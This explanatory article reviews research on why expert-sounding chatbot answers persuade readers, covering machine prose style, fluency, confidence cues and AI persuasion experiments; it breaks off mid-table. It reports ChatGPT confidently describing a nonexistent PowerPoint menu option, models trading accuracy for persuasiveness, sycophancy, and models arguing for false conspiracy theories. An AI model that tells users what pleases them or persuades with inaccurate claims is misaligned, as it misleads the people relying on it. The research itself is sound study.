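# Why expert-sounding answers from language models persuade readers

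## What makes a machine answer sound expert

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Post-training, a further round of training, shapes how they answer people. Their answers often read as if a specialist had written them, with technical terms, orderly steps and an assured tone, and wrong answers can read this way as easily as right ones. Psychologists, linguists and researchers in human–computer interaction have studied why readers believe the wrong answers, but they disagree about whether the cause is the style of the answer, the information in it, or the reader's readiness to defer to a machine.

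*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024) describes a study in which sixteen people asked chatbots for instructions on PowerPoint and Excel tasks. The chatbots ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. One participant, P15, wanted a shape to move down a slide and back up "almost like a zigzag". ChatGPT gave numbered steps: insert the shape, open the Animations tab, choose More Motion Paths, scroll down, select the zigzag option, and click OK. According to the paper, the software had no zigzag option, and P15 could not find one. P15 still trusted the chatbot, saying "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI".

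P15 was not entirely typical, since only four of the sixteen participants said they trusted this plain version of ChatGPT on the PowerPoint tasks. Fourteen trusted a second assistant, which the researchers had built by giving GPT-4 access to the software's documentation. Only three participants recognised that a language model does not always give facts, and nobody finished a task. The researchers rated the plain version's PowerPoint help as 37.5% accurate on average, and eight participants thought it accurate. They rated the second assistant's help as 64.4% accurate, and twelve participants thought it accurate. Khurana and colleagues' conclusion that users could not recognise the difference in accuracy is probably too strong, because more participants did think the better assistant was accurate, and a sample of sixteen would often miss a real difference of that size. The interviews are more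 telling, as they show that fourteen participants assumed the second assistant was correct because its answers were well formatted.

### Expert style and its parts

Expert style is the set of features that make a text sound as if a specialist wrote it: technical vocabulary, ordered steps, qualifications ("depending on your version"), references, and an assured tone. Specialists tend to combine qualifications with assurance, hedging the details while staying firm on the main point. The zigzag answer had the ordered steps, the menu vocabulary and the assured tone, but no references. The same features appear in two kinds of text that often accompany an answer. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer, and a post-hoc explanation is a justification it writes after it has produced the answer.

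Expert style is easy to confuse with fluency and credibility. Fluency is how easily a text reads, which psychologists define as the reader's feeling of ease in processing the words. Numbered steps probably raise fluency, but long technical words lower it, so a text can sound more expert while being harder to read. Readers can also find a text easier to read without finding it more credible. *Critical tipping point* (2023), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, describes an experiment in which readers rated machine-written content as clearer and more appealing than human-written content, but about equally credible.

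The other idea is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message, whether or not they are true. Linguists use "informationally dense" differently, for prose that packs many nouns into few clauses. The sentence "The implementation of robust optimization supports the enhancement of overall performance" is dense in that sense but contains almost nothing anyone could check.

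### How machine prose differs from human prose

The most careful measurements of the style come from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025). The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave the first passage to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3), asked each for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the output with what the human author wrote next. After removing refusals and unusable outputs, they had 8,290 texts left. In every passage they counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied how language varies between speech and writing.

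Although the researchers had asked for a match, GPT-4o's grammar was far from the human authors' (the examples below are made up):

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (human rate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The shape moves down, *following the path*" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That the path is fixed* limits the effect" | 2.6 |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "the *implementation* of the change" | 2.1 |
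| Phrasal coordination | "*speed and accuracy*" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "the path was changed" | about 0.5 |

These differences are large enough for a program to identify a text's source from them. Given only the 66 features, a classifier picked the right source out of seven (the human author or one of the six models) 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It misclassified only 4.2% of machine texts as human.

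The first four features in the table are typical of noun-heavy, academic prose, and the models used them even when continuing speech or fiction. But GPT-4o also overused words that belong to no specialism, using "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did and "camaraderie" 162 times as often. Reinhart and colleagues suspect that experts find such words overwritten. If so, the style may impress novices, who are least able to check the content, more than it impresses people who know the genre.

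The style seems to come mostly from post-training. Llama 3 comes as a base model, which continues text, and as an "instruct" model, which is trained further to answer questions. The base versions used most stylistic features at close to human rates, while the instruct versions did not, and model size made little difference.

Models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3 still show at least part of this pattern. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that every model it covered used longer words than people do in every genre. The models also used more nominalizations and participial clauses, except when Qwen models wrote fiction. Compared with essays people wrote themselves, essays written with a model had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Many of the missing pronouns are first-person, and arguments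 from the writer's own experience disappear with them. Even when asked to make only minimal edits to an existing essay, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%.

Peer review is a useful test because the human writers are experts too. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared human reviews with those of twelve models. The human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516. On a standard readability formula that estimates the years of schooling needed to read a text, the human reviews scored 13.1 and Llama 3.3 70B's scored 25.4, but those of Claude Haiku 4.5, the wordiest model, scored 13.7. So difficulty varies widely between models and does not rise with length. The models also used a less varied vocabulary, though this may be partly because their reviews were longer, and any writer repeats more words in a longer text.

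The evidence is thinner for two parts of expert style, qualifications and references. GPT-4o used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, but the Llama models used them less often. Models may even be weak on references. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), models writing scientific prose tend to leave references out, and often delete them when asked to improve a human text. The differences in that comparison were modest, and its statistical model explained under 6% of the variation. A chatbot connected to a search engine may well behave differently.

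### What readers notice

Readers notice some of this. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes an experiment that Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Seventy people and seven chatbots, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini, wrote short descriptions of themselves in German, and ten human judges guessed whether a person or a machine had written each text. The judges were right about 83% of the time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports that they recognised 95% of the human texts and 71% of the machine texts. Eight of the ten gave length as a clue, and six mentioned language that was too analytical, too technical or too polished. When the researchers repeated the analysis on texts of similar length, accuracy fell to about 74%, which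 suggests that the judges' success depended only partly on length.

Although the judges recognised the manner, they rated the chatbots more favourably than the human writers on all five standard personality traits, with the widest gap on emotional stability, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*. The panel was small, with ten judges. Because a self-description has no right answer, the experiment tested the impression a text makes, not whether readers believe a false claim.

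The detection rate does not seem to hold across settings. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Japanese readers did best on text from Claude 3.5, which 56.8% correctly attributed to a machine. Only 31.5% correctly attributed the human-written texts to a person.

Length also matters because a longer text has room for more claims. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the machine's messages averaged 237 words against 200 for the human ones, and contained a higher share of long words (25.6% against 21.5%). An experiment that only compares machine text with human text therefore varies style and length together, so researchers cannot tell which one persuaded the reader.

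### Believing, trusting, relying and telling apart

"Readers believe the machine" can mean several different things, and experiments measure them differently.

- Persuasion is a change in what the reader believes. Researchers measure it before and after reading, or against a control group that read something else.
- Trust is the reader's attitude that a source can be relied on, and it usually comes from ratings.
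- Reliance is acting on an answer, for example by adopting it as one's own. Overreliance is adopting wrong answers.
- Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as distinct from trusting all answers more or less.

A fifth quantity, the calibration gap, is the difference between how often readers think a model is right and how confident the model is.

Discrimination is the least intuitive of these. Suppose one reader accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, and another accepts 60% of the correct and 20% of the wrong. The first reader adopts more correct answers but cannot tell them from the wrong ones at all. A common measure from signal detection theory captures this:

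$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct answers the reader accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, and $z$ converts a share into units of the normal distribution. The first reader scores 0 and the second about 1.1.

The same measure can show how well readers tell machine text from human text. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, readers averaged 0.54 on general-interest texts and 0.21 on scientific ones, which is not far from guessing. Expert style is normal in scientific writing, which may be why the machine's version of it stood out less there. Neither figure measures how well the readers could tell true from false.

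*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people respond to chatbots' false answers and draws a further distinction between scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking, verification is using another source to check it, and reliance is using the response in a decision. The paper criticises existing research for often conflating the three.

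The software-help study shows that people can rely on an answer whether or not they are sceptical of it. P15 relied on the answer without setting out to check it, and did not become sceptical even when the option turned out to be missing from PowerPoint. Another participant, P06, was sceptical, remarking that you cannot know whether the plain chatbot's steps work until you apply them. A questionnaire about trust would put these two people at opposite ends, although both tried the steps.

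### The resemblance to sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the person or matches their view, even when this makes the answer less accurate. Expert style is similar in that the answer fits the person's expectations, which does not make it right. Post-training on human approval is a plausible source of both.

Sycophancy fits the content of an answer to the user's opinion, whereas expert style fits its form to the user's idea of what a good answer looks like. To tell them apart, a tester can ask a model the same factual question twice, hinting first that they believe the answer is yes and then that they believe it is no. A sycophantic model changes its answer to match the hint, while a model that only writes in expert style gives the same answer both times, with the same terms and numbered steps, even though this means contradicting the user once.

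Real answers can mix the two. ChatGPT repeated P15's own word, "zigzag", as the name of a menu option, so the answer matched what P15 hoped to find, in the form P15 expected from a manual. This was not sycophancy in the usual sense, because P15 had offered no opinion for ChatGPT to agree with.

### One wrong answer in two styles

To find out what style does on its own, an experimenter has to change the style and leave the claims alone. Take the question of whether adding salt makes water boil sooner, and an invented wrong answer in plain style:

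> Yes. Salt makes water boil at a lower temperature, so the pot boils sooner. How much sooner depends on how much salt you add.

Here is the same answer in expert style:

> Yes. The addition of sodium chloride produces a reduction in the boiling point of water. The process has two stages: (1) dissolution of the salt lowers the temperature at which boiling begins; (2) the solution, requiring less heating, reaches that temperature sooner. The magnitude of the effect depends on the salt concentration.

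Both versions are wrong because dissolved salt raises the boiling point of water, though by well under one degree Celsius at the amounts cooks use. The second version adds nominalizations, a participial clause, a chemical name and numbered stages, but no new claims. It has no reference because a reference is itself a checkable claim, so adding one would change the information as well as the style. References are the hardest of the five parts of expert style to test separately.

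Now show each version to a different, randomly chosen group of readers, with the same statement about where the answer came from, and count how many accept it. The effect of style is the acceptance of the wrong answer in expert style minus the acceptance of the same answer in plain style:

$$E = A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{plain}}$$

If 60% of readers accept the expert version of a wrong answer and 45% accept the plain one, $E$ is 15 percentage points. Zero would mean that style made no difference, and a negative value would mean that expert style made readers more wary. Running the same comparison on a correct answer is also useful. If expert style raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, it has made readers more trusting in general, with little change in their ability to tell the two apart. If it raises acceptance of wrong answers more, it has made that ability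 worse.

The zigzag answer does not allow this calculation because P15 saw only one version of it. It also fits each of the three explanations that researchers have proposed. It came in tidy numbered steps, it included the names of real tabs and buttons around the missing option, and P15 said of such systems, "Because it is AI, how can it be wrong?" On the style view, readers take an expert manner as a sign of competence, so $E$ should be clearly above zero even when the claims are identical. On the information view, the claims themselves persuade readers, whether true or false, so $E$ should shrink towards zero when both versions contain the same claims. On the deference view, people believe an answer because a machine gave it and then stop checking, so acceptance should be high for both versions whenever readers know that a machine wrote them.

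## The view that style persuades by itself

The idea that an expert manner can persuade people by itself is much older than chatbots. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments in which psychologists varied how a message looked or sounded, then asked people whether it was true, how satisfying it was, or how clever its author seemed. A result for one of these judgments may not hold for the others.

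### Two routes to persuasion

In the best-known theory, the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that a message can persuade by two routes. On the central route, readers think through the arguments, so only strong arguments persuade them. On the peripheral route, readers lack the time, interest or knowledge to do this and rely on cues, such as the message's length, the number of arguments or the apparent expertise of the source.

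Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this by giving undergraduates a message in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation, which most of them opposed. They varied the strength of the arguments, the expertise of the source, and whether the exam would affect the students themselves. Students who would be affected were persuaded mainly by the strength of the arguments, and the others mainly by the expertise of the source. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. The quality of the arguments mattered more when readers were highly involved, and the endorser (a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen) mattered more when they were not.

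Shelly Chaiken, another social psychologist, made a similar division between systematic and heuristic processing. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long message must have a lot behind it". Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, point out that readers often have to assess an argument carefully to notice that it is weak, so someone who follows the length rule will hardly respond to quality. They cite an experiment in which such readers agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with one of three. Chaiken's heuristic route is narrower than the peripheral route, which also covers influences that involve no rule, such as a pleasant association. This difference probably matters in practice, because it is easier to drop a rule after learning that it is unreliable than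 to drop a feeling.

These experiments do not show that style persuades. Nine arguments contain more information than three, and a label naming an expert source is not part of the prose. The style view also requires readers to infer from the way a text is written that an expert wrote it. That inference was reasonable when writing like a specialist took years of training.

The theory also has critics. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a model in which a person's mental capacity expands with the demands of the task, so that readers can take in arguments and cues together. If so, style can sway careful readers too. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, object that "argument quality" conflates how desirable a policy's effects would be with how likely they are. When they varied the two separately,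 texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. Readers on the central route may therefore have been responding to attractive promises rather than checking whether claims were true.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Research on fluency provides the cleanest evidence that form alone can change whether people judge a statement true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. Colour is no evidence about geography, so neither the information nor the source can explain the difference.

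The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign that they have met the claim before, and familiar claims are more often true than unfamiliar ones. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit Reber and Schwarz with first testing this idea as an explanation for why repeated statements seem truer. Schwarz et al. (2020) review related effects of ease on judgments of trust, risk, popularity and beauty.

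But the effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.49 for repeating a statement. It may also depend on the text being easier to read than the reader expected, as *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) discusses. If so, chatbots may gain less from smooth writing over time, because people who read it all day come to expect it.

Fluency also fits poorly with the two-route theory, which implies that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, should resist irrelevant cues. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* reports five experiments that replicated truthiness, the tendency to believe a claim more when it comes with a photograph that is no evidence for it. The experiments gave very little evidence that need for cognition changed this tendency. People with a high need for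 cognition may even have been more susceptible to the effect of repetition when nobody had warned them.

### A confident performance

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly gave the most famous demonstration of persuasion by manner in 1973, when they hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Fox", an authority on applying mathematical game theory to the education of physicians. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), they wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecturer could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if the content was meaningless. Armstrong (1980) reports that the actor, who had an invented biography and an authoritative voice, spoke for an hour in contradictions, false logic and references to unrelated topics. His 55 listeners, on three occasions, were psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They rated the lecture clear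 and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense.

The 1973 Doctor Fox study had no comparison lecture, so we can't tell how much of the approval came from the performance. The ratings are also weak evidence that listeners believed the lecture, because a person can find a talk stimulating without accepting anything in it. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) repeated the study with the original video and concluded that the lecture had not led students to believe they had learned something.

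A later experiment with better controls varied both how expressive the lecturer was and how much content the lecture contained. According to the abstract reprinted in Discover's *Boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated the lecture and then took a 26-item test. Their ratings reflected the amount of content when the lecturer was dull, but not when the lecturer was highly expressive. This is the better evidence for the style view, because it shows an attractive manner making people insensitive to a real difference in substance. However, students of the expressive lecturer also scored higher on the test, so manner can help people learn and deserves some of the credit they give it.

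Confidence is a part of manner that carries over easily to text. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One gave moderate probabilities that roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the two that examined perceived knowledge, confidence affected how knowledgeable the adviser seemed. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

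People can set the heuristic aside when they see evidence of how well an adviser's confidence matches its accuracy, and they probably do so more readily when the comparison takes little effort. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seems very certain. An adviser can even gain by sounding less confident on average, as long as the confidence varies from one prediction to the next. So a chatbot that hedges some points and asserts others might impress careful readers more than one that sounds certain of everything, even if it hedges the wrong points.

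### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested explanations, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, they gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation, with or without irrelevant neuroscience.

One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was circular, since it only restated that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The neuroscience versions added that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuits "known to be involved in self-knowledge", a detail that improves neither explanation.

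The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

Other researchers have repeated the study many times and mostly found a modest effect. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average gain of 0.25 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias, which would inflate that figure, and results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss to a large gain. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they felt they understood. It was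 weaker for mock-trial verdicts and ratings of how convincing a text was, which are closer to measuring belief.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered replication online with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the 2008 study, the increase did not differ reliably between good and bad explanations. Experts were not drawn to the neuroscience, but they were not reliably better than others at telling good explanations from bad. The ratings were also noisy, because they depended about as much on which psychological finding was being explained as on the quality of the explanation.

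In the same paper, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge in class. They gave the highest ratings to the good explanation without neuroscience, which scored 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.28 for the good explanation with neuroscience. The test covered explanations of only one finding, but it shows that unnecessary neuroscience can lower an explanation's rating.

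It is less clear that the effect comes from style. The sentence about the frontal lobe makes a claim that readers could check, so it adds information, though irrelevant information. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, also found that explanations with technical terms did no better than explanations that simply mentioned the brain, so the technical vocabulary seems to have had no additional effect.

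The same paper's result on length fits the style view better. The researchers lengthened some explanations with superfluous psychological wording, shortened others that contained neuroscience, and tested them on 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers. On a scale from −3 to 3, long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Neuroscience had a separate effect of about the same size (0.34 with it, 0.11 without). Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a larger difference than either, so these readers were also paying attention to content. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier work in which people preferred longer explanations, and also explanations that gave a phenomenon an empty label.

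One well-known version of the effect has failed to replicate. An early study reported that readers agreed more with an article's conclusions when it included a picture of a brain scan. Michael et al. (2013) combined that study's data with ten experiments of their own and found that the image had little or no influence. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reached a similar conclusion and noted that people sometimes cite a separate 2008 study as evidence about brain images although it used none. They also argue that readers can reasonably be persuaded by an image that conveys relevant information.

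### When long words backfire

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that long words lowered readers' ratings of a text or its author, which is evidence against the view that sounding expert is enough to persuade. He first asked 110 Stanford undergraduates about their writing, and 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments with Stanford students to test whether this works. The table gives the average ratings.

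| What changed | Students | Scale | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in an admissions essay, swapped for the longest synonyms in a thesaurus | 71 | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Translation of Descartes, with his name given | 39 (both Descartes rows) | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translations, author anonymous | | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
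| Long words in a sociology abstract, swapped for short ones | 85 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Font | 51 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Printer toner, normal or running low | 27 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer argues that long words make a text harder to read, and that readers blame the author for the difficulty. The toner result supports him indirectly. When readers could obviously attribute the difficulty to a faded page instead, they overcorrected and rated the author as more intelligent.

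The experiments are small, and some of the statistics are weaker than the paper reports. It gives the differences in the admissions and Descartes experiments as significant at the 5% level, but a standard test on the printed values gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The correlation between complexity and rating in the admissions experiment is significant at the 5% level. All five experiments point in the direction the fluency account predicts, which is some reassurance. But in the Descartes experiment, adding the famous name raised ratings by about 1.7 points, roughly twice the effect of the simpler translation, which suggests that style may not be the main influence.

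Fluency cannot account for more recent findings on jargon. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and found that, under some conditions, jargon makes explanations more satisfying even though it makes them harder to understand. They argue that readers notice a gap in an incomplete explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Their paper *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* notes that some earlier researchers found that jargon helps and others that it harms.

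The two results are compatible if long words have different effects in different texts. Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words with longer synonyms in essays that had little to explain, so the long words could only make the essays harder to read. He says that his findings concern needless complexity, that a long word may well help when it is the right one, and that experts may find jargon easy and its absence suspicious. In an explanation, a technical term can stand for a mechanism that the reader does not know about. The invented answer about salt and boiling water probably uses long words needlessly, because every cook knows the ordinary name for sodium chloride. Its numbered stages might help it persuade, but its vocabulary might well make readers more wary.

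The evidence suggests that clear expert prose persuades readers more than jargon used for its own sake. Such prose is orderly, easy to follow and assured, and it uses a technical term where something seems to need explaining. Chatbots write this way, but they also write noun-heavy prose that slows readers down. A comparison that combines the two styles could find no effect because they cancel each other out.

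### What the view predicts for machine answers

If readers respond to the manner of an answer without examining its claims, expert style should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Suppose that readers accept 70% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones in plain style, and that expert style raises these figures to 82% and 60%. Discrimination hardly changes:

$$d'_{\text{plain}} = z(0.70) - z(0.45) \approx 0.65 \qquad d'_{\text{expert}} = z(0.82) - z(0.60) \approx 0.66$$

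Even so, these readers now adopt a third more of the wrong answers. The 2008 neuroscience study suggested a larger gain for bad explanations than for good ones, but Väth and colleagues did not confirm this in a larger sample.

The gain should also be largest where readers cannot check the answer, because the subject is unfamiliar, time is short or the answer is hard to test. It should shrink towards zero or turn negative among people who know the subject, as it did for the neuroscience experts. If readers are following rules of thumb, giving them a stake in the answer should weaken the effect, whereas a feeling of ease may influence attentive readers nearly as much as careless ones. Experiments can test these predictions directly by rewording a chatbot's answers while keeping the claims fixed.

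Judging by the classic results, any gain from style is probably modest, perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation or less, and smaller for belief than for satisfaction. The view also has trouble explaining why P15, one of the participants, kept trusting ChatGPT after failing to find the zigzag option. If readers rely on style instead of checking, it should no longer persuade them once they have checked.

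## The view that information persuades and style only carries it

A simpler explanation is that people believe chatbots because chatbots give them reasons. On this view, facts and arguments that seem relevant change readers' minds, and the expert manner is only the form they come in. Its main defenders are a group of frequent co-authors that includes Kobi Hackenburg, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. The psychologist Tom Stafford, the most optimistic of those who hold it, argues in *Language models are persuasive* (2025) that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and not through any magic words. He adds that the novelty is their ability to do this in conversation on a large scale.

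Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to change someone's mind. The results may not fully apply to ordinary answers, such as the PowerPoint help that P15 wanted.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

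A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then looked for what makes a model more persuasive. The table shows each gain next to the effect without that change. The baselines come from the version that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

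| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
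| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. It scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no reliable effect. The estimate for computation comes from a trend across all models, but commercial models alone showed no reliable trend.

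The result that matters most to the information view comes from varying the model's instructions. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the others added strategies from research on persuasion. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with a 27% larger effect than the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which ties an issue to the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views before arguing, both did worse than the basic prompt.

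However, the prompt changed more than the facts. A model that packs its replies with evidence probably also writes longer and more technical text, which sounds more like a specialist's.

### How well the number of claims predicts persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density by having GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. To use invented examples, "Rents rose by 9% last year" would count as one claim, and "everyone deserves a decent home" would count as none. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

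Prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76, but this estimate was very imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). The estimated slope was more precise, at 0.30 points of persuasion per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). In a separate analysis, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages don't explain why one person changed their mind and another did not.

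The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so anything else that a prompt changed along with that number could explain part of the correlation. The reward model's results suggest that something else does matter. Selecting replies with it added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest must have come from better claims, better wording, or something else that the count doesn't measure.

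### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate every claim for accuracy, and its ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.84. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the prompt that made models most persuasive also made some of them less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version.

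Hackenburg and colleagues think a model's errors are more likely a byproduct of making more claims than a source of persuasion, even though a model can invent whatever suits its case. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their better evidence is that, once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

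False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, but no better. Stafford compares this to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, where a speaker chooses words for how they sound, without caring whether they are true.

### Calling the source an AI or an expert

If people are persuaded by a message's content, it should matter little who they think wrote it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human tone.

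Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Of the participants in the "expert" group, 45% later described the speaker as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the data. This result is less decisive than it seems, because the losing model included the label, the tone and every interaction between them and the type of belief, and was probably penalised heavily for these six extra terms.

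The study is good evidence that the model's persuasiveness did not depend on people knowing it was an AI. It is weaker evidence about expert style, because the change in tone made the model sound more human, not more or less expert. It also cannot show how much the facts contributed, because every group received them. Both labels described a source that people might reasonably trust. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, quotes Boissin as accepting that source effects may matter in other settings. Boissin plans to test sources that people distrust.

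Distrust probably does make a model less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people given the stronger of two warnings about bias rated a model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that they do so "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". If that is right, being seen as AI can even weaken a chatbot's influence.

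### Arguing for a false conclusion

The model in the label study always argued against beliefs that experts reject. It may have succeeded because it had good evidence, or anything that looked like evidence might have worked. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tried to find out which. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

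| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
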